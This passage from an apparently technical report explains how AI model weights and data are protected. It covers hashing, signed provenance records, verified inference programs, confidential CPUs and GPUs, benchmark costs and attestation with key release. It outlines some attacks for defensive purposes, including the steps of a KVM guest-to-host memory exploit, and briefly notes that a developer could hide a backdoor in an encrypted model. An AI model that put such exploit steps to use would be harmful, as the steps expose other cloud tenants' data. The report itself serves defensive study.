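The check in step 5 is slow for large models. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. At that rate, a 500-gigabyte weights file would take about 25 minutes, and many operators would be tempted to skip the check. Common hash functions are slow on such files because each step needs the result of the one before.

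Sentry hashes the model on the GPU instead. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The best version reads the weights directly from where they sit in the GPU's memory, so GPT2-XL needed only 54 megabytes of extra space. This version hashed 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special circuits. Signing took another 9 milliseconds.

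Datasets are harder to check because training programs shuffle the records and often mix several suppliers' data. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the individual records:

L = h(r₁) + h(r₂) + … + h(r_k) mod q

If q is 16 and three records have the hashes 9, 14 and 5, the hashes add up to 28, and subtracting 16 leaves 12. The result is the same in whatever order the program reads the records. Real hashes are much longer, and Sentry adds them in 16-bit pieces. It keeps a running total for each supplier and compares it with the total that the supplier signed. On 50,000 small photographs, in batches of 32, authentication took 13% of the data preparation time, compared with 41% on a CPU.

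The total is complete only after every record has been processed, so when the check fails, the model will already have trained on an altered record and the developer has to go back to an earlier copy. In Gan and Ghodsi's example, the hash covers an image's pixels but not its label, which would need the same protection. An attacker who can alter many records at once can also find matching sums much more easily than matching ordinary hashes, so a serious deployment should probably use totals longer than Sentry's 64 bytes.

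The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL. They also assume that the computers that sign and verify are secure, but LiteLLM's were not secure in October.

### Records of a whole pipeline

To let others check which data and code went into a model, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, present a system from Intel's research labs that records every stage of its production. Each stage runs in a TEE. Atlas hashes everything that goes in and comes out, and signs a record with a key that the TEE generated:

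record = Sign(H(inputs), H(outputs), H(earlier records), software and settings)

Each record contains the hashes of the records behind its inputs, so an auditor can trace the deployed model back through fine-tuning to the original model and datasets. The hashes would not match if somebody swapped a dataset between two stages, and the chain would have a gap if somebody left out a stage. The records go into a log built as a Merkle tree, so nobody can change old entries unnoticed.

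Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in trials that fine-tuned two kinds of small language model. Reusing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary, and they argue that the system is secure but did not test it with attacks. They exclude side channels and physical attacks, and they trust whoever runs the log to keep the right reference values. The prototype's hardware evidence covers only the central processor, although most training of large models runs on GPUs.

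### Rebuilding software and listing its parts

Both Atlas and ordinary attestation compare software with approved hashes, and somebody has to decide which hashes to approve. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source program, but users install a package made from it, and the two may differ. After the March attack, LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main repository, only in the packages on PyPI.

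Reproducible builds make this kind of substitution visible. Several people independently build the package from the same source code and compare hashes. If they all get the published hash, the package almost certainly came from that source. Builds often differ for harmless reasons, though. The software may record the time or a folder name, or people may use different versions of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Developers have to remove these differences one by one.

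Rebuilding the packages independently from source would probably have exposed both LiteLLM attacks, if someone had compared the results before installing. It cannot expose malicious code in the source, or a corrupted compiler that everyone uses.

A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components and their versions. With complete lists, a company could have found every system that used the infected Mistral library in a single search. AIBOM extends the idea to the software and metadata behind a model. But a list is only a claim without evidence of how the components were put together. SLSA, an industry framework, sets out graded requirements for recording how software is built. In-toto, another framework, lets a project's owner specify who must carry out each step and in what order, and users check signed records against those rules. However, a rule requiring two engineers to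 approve each release would not have stopped the October malware, because the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

### Other tenants on the same server

Secure software can still leak data if it shares a server with an attacker's virtual machine and the hypervisor fails to isolate them. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Researchers from the security firm Terra read about 127 gigabytes of a server's memory from a virtual machine at the cloud company DigitalOcean. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' data.

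KVM confines each virtual machine with a table that translates the machine's memory addresses into real ones, and the processor finds the table through a pointer. Some servers also let customers run a second virtual machine inside the first. The attack used this feature:

1. The attacker sends a reset signal that stops the inner machine.
2. KVM should now restore the outer machine's pointer but skips this step, so the pointer still leads to a page of memory that the kernel, the core of the operating system, has already freed.
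3. The kernel reuses the page, and the attacker fills it with forged entries.
4. The processor treats the entries as the real table. They can name any page on the server.

The flaw let the researchers write to the host kernel's memory as well as read it, and they changed 32 bytes on a server of their own. It affected only AMD processors with nested virtual machines switched on, and many cloud providers had left that feature off. An attacker needed full control of a virtual machine on the server, but cloud customers normally have that control over the machines they rent. Nobody had reported criminal use by November 20.

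The Linux kernel's security team rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat gave it a preliminary rating of 5.6, assuming that an attacker could only crash the machine. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a demonstration that read 127 gigabytes. A security fix in 2022 introduced the flaw, which went unnoticed for almost four years.

At least three other flaws in 2026 let virtual machines breach their isolation from their hosts. Krčmář's *Januscape* describes one that affected both Intel and AMD processors. In September, The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) covered another on Arm chips. PwnEscape followed a month later and exposed host memory in live systems at the cloud company Vercel, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

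A customer who must trust the hypervisor is therefore relying on code in which researchers keep finding serious flaws. Containers offer even less separation, because they share one kernel. Another customer on the same host who used the KVM flaw against a confidential virtual machine should have obtained only encrypted data.

### How far proofs reach

Formal verification covers all of a program's possible inputs, while testing covers only some. Engineers specify precisely what the program must do, describe the program mathematically, and prove that the description meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker then confirms every step of the proof.

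The best-known example of verified code is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers completed the main proof, some 200,000 lines long, in 2009 after roughly 20 person-years of work, including building the tools. Linux has tens of millions of lines, too many to verify in the same way. Researchers have also verified some of the cryptographic code in the Firefox browser and the design of TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts web connections. All these proofs assume that the hardware behaves as specified.

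In December 2026, Kang presented two proofs about programs that run language models. The proofs address zero data retention, a promise that several providers had recently broken. Attestation alone cannot enforce this promise, because an approved program could return the right answer and secretly log the prompt.

Verity is a service that its developers designed for verification, and it runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters. The main property is that a successful answer depends only on the current request r and the approved weights θ. If m and m′ are any two states of the memory left over from earlier requests, then

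Answer(r, θ, m) = Answer(r, θ, m′)

This property is stronger than the usual one, memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. A language model stores intermediate results in a cache while it writes. Suppose Alice asks about her medical record, and Bob's request then reuses the same cache. If some of Alice's entries remain, they could affect Bob's answer even though the program reads only memory it is allowed to read. The proof rules this out and also shows that each answer goes back through the encrypted connection of the person who asked.

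Bastion starts from llama2.c, an existing compact program for running Llama 2 models, and proves that the compiled version cannot create, change or delete files and can write its output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the format of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, so a malicious model file could not bypass these restrictions. The proof does not show that the model's answers are correct, and any program that reads from the private channel needs its own guarantee.

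Commercial services run far larger models on many GPUs at once, with much more complicated software. GPU drivers remain unverified. They are very large, change with every generation of chips, and work with firmware whose source code manufacturers often keep secret. Proofs about the model's own behaviour are even further away, because nobody knows how to specify precisely what a good answer is.

### How AI changes the cost

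AI tools have made it easier to find flaws and to exploit them. LiteLLM warns that AI agents can use a public security patch to work out an attack before users have time to install the patch. Linux developers merged the fix for the KVM flaw on November 2, but corrected kernels did not ship until November 17, which gave anyone studying the code changes a two-week head start.

LiteLLM now distributes fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry before publishing them. This protects organisations with early access, but everyone else unknowingly runs vulnerable software for longer. The company has also had help from Patch the Planet, a programme in which Trail of Bits, in partnership with OpenAI, looks for flaws in open-source projects and proposes fixes.

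*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked the most important work in AI security. They put confidential computing fourth, AI that writes more secure code fifth and formal verification ninth. AI may have made verification a better investment. When people wrote every line of a proof, only small and critical programs justified the expense. AI models can now write long proofs, and nobody has to trust the model, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step.

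People still have to check that the AI has proved the right statement. A program that sends every prompt to a stranger over the network can satisfy a specification that only forbids writing files.

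## Trusted hardware: confidential CPUs and GPUs

Every proof about a program depends on the chip executing it correctly and keeping other software out of the program's memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor allocates each virtual machine's memory, so it can also read that memory. A confidential virtual machine still depends on the hypervisor for processor time and memory, but the processor stops the hypervisor from reading or changing the memory's contents.

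### How the processor keeps the hypervisor out

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM and Ohio State University, describes how the processor creates a temporary memory key for each confidential virtual machine. An encryption engine in the memory controller uses the key to encrypt all data going to the memory modules and decrypt all data coming back. Neither the hypervisor nor a neighbouring virtual machine ever receives the key.

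Encryption alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from rearranging memory. Suppose the hospital's virtual machine runs a web server that hands out a public leaflet. The hypervisor controls the table that maps the virtual machine's addresses to physical memory, and it could point the leaflet's entry at a page (a 4,096-byte block) of patient records. The processor would decrypt the records with the right key, and the web server would send them to anyone who asked for the leaflet. The SEVered attack of 2018 worked much like this.

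AMD's SEV-SNP addresses this with a second table that has an entry for each page of physical memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page and the address that machine uses for it. If the hypervisor moves the patient records to the leaflet's address, the entry no longer matches and the processor blocks the access. The virtual machine must also accept each page before using it, so the hypervisor cannot swap in another page later unnoticed.

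The customer also needs to know that the virtual machine started with the right software, because the untrusted hypervisor loads it. As the hypervisor loads each page into memory, trusted code on the chip adds the page's contents and address to a running hash, much as a TPM does with each piece of startup code. If the hypervisor loads an altered operating system or puts pages at the wrong addresses, the final hash, called the launch measurement, will be different, and the customer can see this in the attestation. The launch measurement covers only what was in memory at the start, so programs that the machine later reads from disk need separate checks.

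Intel's TDX provides much the same protection with a different division of labour.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted manager | A separate security processor on the chip, with AMD's firmware | A module of Intel-signed software in a special mode of the main processor |
| Page ownership | The hypervisor keeps its translation table, and the processor checks it against the table of owners | The module keeps the translation table for private memory, and the hypervisor has to request changes |
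| What the hypervisor gets if it reads a private page | Encrypted data, unless a newer chip hides that too | No usable data |
| Measurements | One for the initial contents | One for the initial contents, and four that software can extend later |

The choice matters little for most customers because either design runs an ordinary operating system. These checks constrain software, but an attacker who can wire a device between the processor and its memory is harder to stop, and several such attacks have succeeded.

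### One batch of scans on an H100

A confidential virtual machine protects data only within the CPU and its private memory. The GPU is a separate device that receives data over PCIe, and anyone with physical access to the inside of the server can tap that connection. NVIDIA's H100 therefore needs its own protected area and an encrypted route into it.

Gu and colleagues worked out how this route functions. NVIDIA publishes the source code of one part of its driver but keeps the GPU's firmware secret, so they modified the driver to log what it did and filled the gaps from patents, talks and forum posts. A few of the details below are their informed guesses. Suppose the hospital has rented an H100 and wants to run its model on a batch of scans:

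1. When the GPU powers up, a small security processor on it checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before starting the other control processors. Firmware with a bad signature does not run.
2. The driver inside the hospital's virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out from their messages. From it they derive 44 keys, with separate ones for different engines, directions and levels of privilege.
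3. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation and only then lets programs use it.
4. The driver encrypts the scans in private memory and copies the encrypted version to a staging buffer. This is ordinary memory, which the host can read.
5. The GPU fetches the encrypted scans, confirms that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into its compute protected region. This region can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory.
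6. The model processes the scans there. A firewall blocks the host from the region, and the GPU's computing units cannot write outside it while they are working on protected data.
7. The GPU encrypts the results with a different key and returns them through the staging buffer.
8. When the hospital gives up the GPU, a reset deletes the keys and wipes the memory before the rest of the server can see it.

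The operator can still put yesterday's encrypted batch back into the buffer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each side keeps a counter that goes into the encryption and advances with every message. The GPU would therefore try to decrypt the old batch with the current count, and the check in step 5 would fail.

To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues acted as a malicious host and read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte block of control registers, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned something else. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of those registers do, and the researchers want the company to explain why they need to stay readable.

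The host can also watch the traffic. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not their headers, and Gu and colleagues could often infer the type of command from the number of parts it had. Large transfers also took visibly longer than small ones. Neither leak exposes a scan, but both give someone who watches for long enough some idea of what the hospital is doing. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later version of the study, still describes the system as hard to inspect.

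The wipe in step 8 protects the hospital from the GPU's next tenant. It probably does not isolate consecutive jobs from each other in the same virtual machine, which may explain the gap that Shumailov and colleagues found in the H100.

### What stays unencrypted inside the GPU

The scans are unencrypted once they reach the protected region. The H100's memory chips sit beside the processor in one sealed package, and NVIDIA protects their contents with the firewall instead of encryption. To read this memory directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the tiny connections inside while the chip was running. NVIDIA considers this too impractical to defend against, and its white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. CPU memory usually sits on removable modules connected by exposed wires, so CPU makers had to encrypt it.

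The omission makes the GPU much faster than it might otherwise be. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300, a more recent NVIDIA GPU, read and wrote its own memory at about 2,900 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, while the encrypted path from the central processor carried 11 gigabytes per second.

That seems a reasonable trade-off for a hospital worried about a curious administrator, but less so for a developer whose weights might attract an attacker at RAND's level 5. Customers may not realise that NVIDIA made this choice. Even Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, which contradicts the analyses by Gu and colleagues and by Yin and Wang.

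### From one GPU to a whole rack

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so it is split across several that exchange data over fast links, which NVIDIA calls NVLink. On Hopper, the H100's generation, these links are unencrypted. NVIDIA's workaround is to give one customer all eight GPUs in a server, so that no other tenant shares the links. This wastes capacity if the customer needs fewer, and it does not protect against someone who taps the links.

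The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts them. The operator can also divide the eight GPUs of a B300 server into groups of one, two, four or eight and rent each group to a different customer. Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, tested this with two customers at once, each with two GPUs. Each virtual machine detected only its own pair. Data moved between two GPUs in the same group at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times as fast as it moved from the virtual machine to a GPU. A fault in the host's software kept them from testing a group of eight, but Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s in confidential mode without that problem.

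Sharing the links creates a new dependency on the program the operator runs to set up the groups and route data through the switches. A customer can check her virtual machine and her GPUs, but not which version of this program is running or what routes it has set. Yin and Wang suggest moving the program into a separate attested virtual machine. Until something like that happens, a customer with several GPUs has to trust the operator a little more than a customer with one does.

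VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026, and shipments are beginning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. NVIDIA says the rack is a single security domain with near-native performance, but its product page includes no measurements to support this and no information on whether a customer can check the routing.

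| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most GPUs in one protected group | 8, all for one customer | 8, or smaller groups on a shared server | 72, according to NVIDIA |
| Data between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| Outside evidence | Study of the internal design; speed tests | Speed tests; two customers sharing one server | Press coverage of NVIDIA's announcements |

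Another announced improvement would remove the staging buffer. A standard called TDISP would let a virtual machine check a GPU and then allow it to read private memory directly, while the PCIe hardware encrypts the traffic. NVIDIA says Blackwell supports this when the CPU, firmware and drivers do too. Both 2026 teams still had to use the buffer.

In October 2026 NVIDIA also began offering Confidential Bare Metal, according to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (the Chinese outlet 界面新闻, 2026). An AI developer rents a whole server from a cloud company and runs it without the company's hypervisor. This could suit a developer that wants to place its weights in many data centres without trusting their operators. The product is too new for anyone to know how well it protects the weights from those operators.

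### Why copying costs more than arithmetic

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, but the speed of copying data to the GPU fell from 55.5 gigabytes per second to 11.3. The GPU computes on unencrypted data inside its package, while everything that passes between it and the virtual machine has to go through software encryption and the staging buffer. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core at a time does this encryption for each GPU. Using 16 threads instead of one cut the speed by almost half.

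Once the weights are on the GPU, a language model needs to move very little data across. It still pays a fixed cost for each command. To produce the next token for every user in a batch, the central processor sends the GPU a long series of short commands, and Asad and Grunseid measured each at 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, with eight requests at a time. The serving program sent about 185 commands per step, so the extra time should be

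185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

Confidential mode lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, which cut throughput by a third. One remedy is to send the GPU fewer commands, and NVIDIA's software can record a sequence of commands and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it replayed a recording.

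Serving programs also save time by copying finished tokens back to the central processor while the GPU starts on the next ones. In confidential mode the program has to wait for each copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. This explains most of the variation in the table below. The B200 results come from Asad and Grunseid, and the B300 results from Yin and Wang. Each cell gives the value without protection, then with it.

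| Model and hardware | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Milliseconds per token | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard software | 64 | 11,137 → 6,805 | 5.48 → 8.28 | 38.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, one B200 | 64 | 2,637 → 2,592 | 21.81 → 22.17 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one B300, standard settings | 128 | 4,522 → 3,550 | 23.64 → 31.10 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one B300, overlap switched off for the protected run | 128 | 4,522 → 4,104 | 23.64 → 26.92 | 9.2% |
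| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 32 | 2,586 → 2,493 | – | 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | 32 | 2,458 → 2,420 | – | 1.5% |

Nemotron's design prevents the software from copying and computing at the same time in either mode, so Nemotron did not lose any overlap between the two. For Qwen3-8B, the wait for the first token also rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds.

Better software recovers most of the loss. Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate thread so that the main program could start the next step. This reduced the loss for a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 to less than 1% with up to 32 requests. A similar change by Yin and Wang on the B300 reduced the loss from 16.5% to 8.3% with 512 requests at once, but they had to return the machine before they could repeat the test.

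The two teams do not fully agree on what causes the slowdown. Yin and Wang attribute it to small copies into newly allocated memory, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32 and accounted for nearly all of the slowdown in their profile. Copies into already allocated memory took only about 6 microseconds longer than usual, close to Asad and Grunseid's figure for small transfers. But the program ran no faster when Yin and Wang changed it to reuse its memory, even though these timings suggest that allocation causes the delay. The two teams used different software, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both recommend keeping data on the GPU and transferring it between the CPU and GPU as rarely as possible.

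Loading a model unavoidably requires moving data from the CPU to the GPU. With standard software, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model onto a protected GPU. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by splitting the file among eight separate GPU connections that they had opened in advance. For a provider that starts new servers when demand rises, this reduction matters more than a few percent of throughput.

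### How far to trust the numbers

Both teams work for companies in the confidential AI business and presumably want the performance loss to look small, but they published losses of 20% to 40% for standard software. In each test, they changed little besides the protection itself. The small differences are less reliable, because Yin and Wang's results are mostly single runs, and Asad and Grunseid put the noise in theirs at about two percentage points, although they repeated the MiniMax tests five times.

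NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance with confidential computing. In the company's own tests of Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, the performance loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%. It averaged about 5% with short prompts, so the advertised figure is better than typical. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

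Newer GPUs alone may not reduce the percentage overhead. In one of Yin and Wang's comparisons, the same workload lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300. The faster chip finishes its calculations sooner, but encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU take just as long.

### Several GPUs, and training

When several GPUs share a model, encrypting the links between them adds overhead that better serving software cannot remove. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10% to 18% loss in bandwidth, and small messages took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. The overhead matters less for long answers, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput when it wrote 256 tokens per request and 1.1% when it wrote 2,048. Using four GPUs instead of eight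 also reduced the traffic, and lowered the speed by only about 6%.

GPUs training a model together constantly exchange data. On eight B200s, confidential mode made each training step 11% to 13% longer with ordinary 16-bit numbers. It made steps 24% longer with 8-bit numbers, which speed up the calculations but not the exchange. At the 16-bit rate, confidential mode would add 10 to 12 days to a 90-day training run.

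A real training run would probably slow down more, because it uses thousands of GPUs in many servers. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data for another server has to go through the central processor at both ends, over the slow encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this effect, so the slowdown from training a leading model this way is still unknown.

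### Other companies' accelerators

Researchers designed protected GPUs before NVIDIA sold any. Graviton, a 2018 design, changed the part of the GPU that receives commands, but the researchers could only emulate the change because they could not alter NVIDIA's chips. Others have built protection into less common AI chips, whose makers gave them more freedom. Almost all published measurements, however, are of NVIDIA's products.

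Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. In November 2025 it announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on TPUs inside what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. The service handles requests from Google's own products, such as Pixel phones. Amazon's Trainium chips run in servers based on its Nitro system, which moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards. Amazon says its staff have no way to log in to the part of a Nitro server that customers use.

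In both cases one company designs the protection and runs the data centre. This may keep out a rogue employee very well, but it offers less to a customer who distrusts the company itself. With an NVIDIA GPU in another company's cloud, the operator and the signer of the GPU's attestation are different companies, so they would have to collude or one would have to break into the other.

AMD makes both CPUs and GPUs. Its CPUs are among the most common hosts for confidential virtual machines, and it has designed an extension, SEV-TIO, that would let trusted devices read a virtual machine's private memory. Its Helios rack competes with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin. VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA, which builds confidential computing into every component, with AMD, which puts open standards first. The contrast is loose, since an open standard for links can also include encryption. A customer who needs protected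 GPUs would have to ask AMD which parts of Helios confidential computing covers, and would find far fewer independent tests than for NVIDIA.

### Trusting the maker and its factories

Confidential hardware removes the cloud operator from the trusted computing base but leaves the chip maker in it. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and says no software can read it. Anyone who relies on the GPU's attestations also trusts that nobody kept a copy of the key when the chip was made. Someone with a copy could sign false attestations that pass off an ordinary computer as a protected H100.

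NVIDIA also signs the firmware. If an intruder or a government got the company to sign a malicious version, the GPU would accept it at startup. Attestation would reveal a measurement that was not on the approved list, but NVIDIA also publishes that list, so the malicious version could be added to it. A customer using a machine with an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU has to trust both manufacturers, because both chips handle her data unencrypted.

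Some boards reduce this dependence slightly. According to Gu and colleagues, these boards carry an extra security chip from another company, Microchip, which also checks the firmware of the GPU's own security processor. An attacker would have to get past both this check and the GPU's built-in one. The extra check helps against tampered firmware, but not against a flaw in the GPU's design.

A chip's maker rarely owns the whole production line. NVIDIA designs its GPUs, TSMC manufactures them, and other companies assemble the boards and servers. A saboteur at any of these companies could, in principle, alter the circuit or swap a part. Model weights face this risk at every site that holds them. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a model deployed across several countries is only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre it runs on, because a thief needs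 just one copy.

### Open roots of trust

Open designs let outsiders study the chips that customers have to trust, look for flaws and propose repairs. OpenTitan, a project that the nonprofit lowRISC runs with Google and others, publishes the complete design of a security chip that can check a computer's firmware at startup. Caliptra, an open design from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a block of circuitry that chip makers can build into a larger processor to hold its identity key and measure the first code it runs. For confidential computing itself, Keystone provides an open framework for building TEEs on RISC-V, a processor standard that anyone may use.

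These projects open up only the root of trust, a small part of the system. A GPU with Caliptra inside would still have secret firmware and circuits, and perhaps another thousand unexplained registers.

An open design also does not prove that the factory followed it. Nobody can check a chip the way people check a program, by independently rebuilding it from source code and comparing hashes. An inspector can grind a few sample chips down layer by layer and compare them with the design under a microscope. This destroys the samples, so the chip in a customer's server is always one that has not been inspected this way.

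## Attestation and key release: how the layers are joined

A hospital that rents a protected server can use attestation to check the server's chip, firmware and program. With key release, the server receives the key to the records or the model weights only if it passes this check, so only approved software can decrypt them.

### From challenge to decision

The following sequence for Intel TDX comes from *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of protected servers on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS.

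1. Challenge: the customer sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that she has never used before.
2. Measurement: the virtual machine asks the processor for a report of its launch measurement and of the registers that recorded its startup. It can add 64 bytes of its own, usually a hash of the nonce and of a public key it has just created.
3. Signed report: an Intel-signed program on the same server, the quoting enclave, signs the report with an attestation key (AK) so that people elsewhere can check it.
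4. Certificate chain: the customer checks the signature, then the certificate for the attestation key, then the certificate for the processor that issued it, and so on up to Intel's root certificate. She also downloads Intel's lists of revoked certificates and current security patches.
5. Comparison: she compares the measurements with her reference values. She also confirms that the nonce is hers and that debug mode is off.
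6. Decision: if everything matches, she sends her data or a key. Otherwise she sends nothing.

In symbols, the signed report is

report = Sign_AK(measurements, H(nonce ‖ public key))

The nonce guards against replay. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes an audit of WhatsApp's AI system that found attestation reports with no guarantee of freshness. An attacker who stole the keys of a single session could have reused its report indefinitely, on a fake server anywhere. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, has since changed the design.

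Most customers will not want to do steps 4 and 5 themselves. They can send the report to a service such as Intel Trust Authority, which checks it and returns a signed summary called a token. Customers who do this have to trust the service too.

### A second report for the GPU

The processor cannot measure the GPU, which is a separate chip with its own firmware and usually a different maker, so the GPU produces its own report. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for NVIDIA's Hopper chips. Each time the GPU starts, it creates an attestation key and certifies it with the identity key built into the chip. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report. The virtual machine then follows the certificates up to NVIDIA, checks with NVIDIA whether any of them has been revoked, and downloads the reference values for that firmware version.

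On a server with an H200, the CPU and GPU checks together took 1.16 seconds on average. The test ran on one machine, and the team had to skip a signature check and some GPU measurements that its software did not recognise. A complete check over a network would therefore take somewhat longer, but a delay of a second or two at the start of a session hardly matters.

A GPU report by itself shows only that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode, possibly in a different server. Intel's service for checking the CPU and GPU reports together did not work on Google Cloud when CENSUS tried it, so CENSUS linked the two reports by hand. The virtual machine created a certificate and put the certificate's hash into the CPU report. After checking that report, the customer opened an encrypted connection and accepted only that certificate. The virtual machine then checked the GPU and sent the result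 over this connection. The customer relies on the measured code in the virtual machine to have checked the GPU that the machine will use.

This makes the CPU report more important than the GPU report. The GPU report covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver in the virtual machine, so a malicious driver could tamper with the set-up of the encrypted route without changing the report. The customer can rule this out only if the CPU-side measurements include the driver.

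### A hospital's records and a developer's model

In the NIST draft of May 2026, Bartock and colleagues take a small medical example through four stages, numbered 0 to 3. They encrypt a model that predicts diabetes risk and release its key to an Intel TDX virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The demonstration has one owner and no GPU. In another deployment, a developer could own the model and a hospital the records, with neither controlling the cloud.

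Stage 0 prepares the machine. The developer encrypts the model, keeps the model key in a key management system outside the cloud, and uploads only the encrypted file. The hospital and the developer review the program that will run the model and record its measurement. The cloud operator then starts the virtual machine. Nobody has yet checked what is running, so the operator could start an altered version, but could not read the model without the key.

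Stage 1 sets up the attestation service. The virtual machine creates a key pair, keeps the private key in its protected memory and includes the public key in its report. Intel's service checks the report and issues a token. If the operator has altered the program, the measurement in the token will not match the expected one. An intruder in the attestation service could do more harm by signing a token for a machine with no protection. On Azure, the demonstration reaches Intel TDX through a virtual TPM, a software version of the TPM chip. Sardar (2025), a researcher at TU Dresden, asks who owns the secret from which the virtual TPM's main key is derived. If the cloud company does, part of the evidence may again depend on the operator.

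In stage 2, the developer sets up a key broker, a program that decides which tokens to accept. Its rules should require Intel TDX, current security patches, the agreed measurement and, if the model needs a GPU, a valid GPU report. The sample policy in the draft requires Intel TDX, but it lists no measurement, and the setting that enforces current patches is "false" even though the accompanying text describes patches as a condition. Under this policy, the cloud operator could in principle run their own program on a TDX machine, request the key and copy the model. A developer who adapts the demonstration for real use would have to add the measurement and turn on patch enforcement.

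To get the model key in stage 3, the virtual machine sends its token to the broker, which compares it with the policy. The key management system then applies its own policy before it releases the model key to the broker. The broker encrypts the model key with a new wrapping key, and encrypts the wrapping key with the virtual machine's public key. An operator who records the traffic cannot recover the model key from it. The virtual machine recovers the key and decrypts the model.

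The hospital should run its own attestation check rather than rely on the developer's broker. It sends its own nonce, checks the attestation report against its own copy of the measurement, and only then sends records over a connection tied to that report. In NIST's demonstration, the model rated a 37-year-old with a blood glucose reading of 128 as high-risk, and the program then cleared the decrypted model from memory.

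| Key | Who holds it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | The developer and, after release, the virtual machine | Decrypt any copy of the model file |
| Virtual machine's private key | The virtual machine | Recover the model key from recorded traffic |
| Connection key | The hospital and the virtual machine | Read the records sent in that session |
| Processor's attestation key | The quoting enclave on the server | Sign false reports |
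| Token-signing key | The attestation service | Approve a machine that has no protection |

Even when every check succeeds, the parties can still harm each other. The cloud operator can switch the machine off or study the size and timing of its traffic. An operator with physical access may also be able to forge an attestation report, as *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated on Intel TDX. The developer could hide a backdoor in the model, which the hospital cannot inspect because it is encrypted. A malicious user at the hospital could try to copy the model by sending it many queries.

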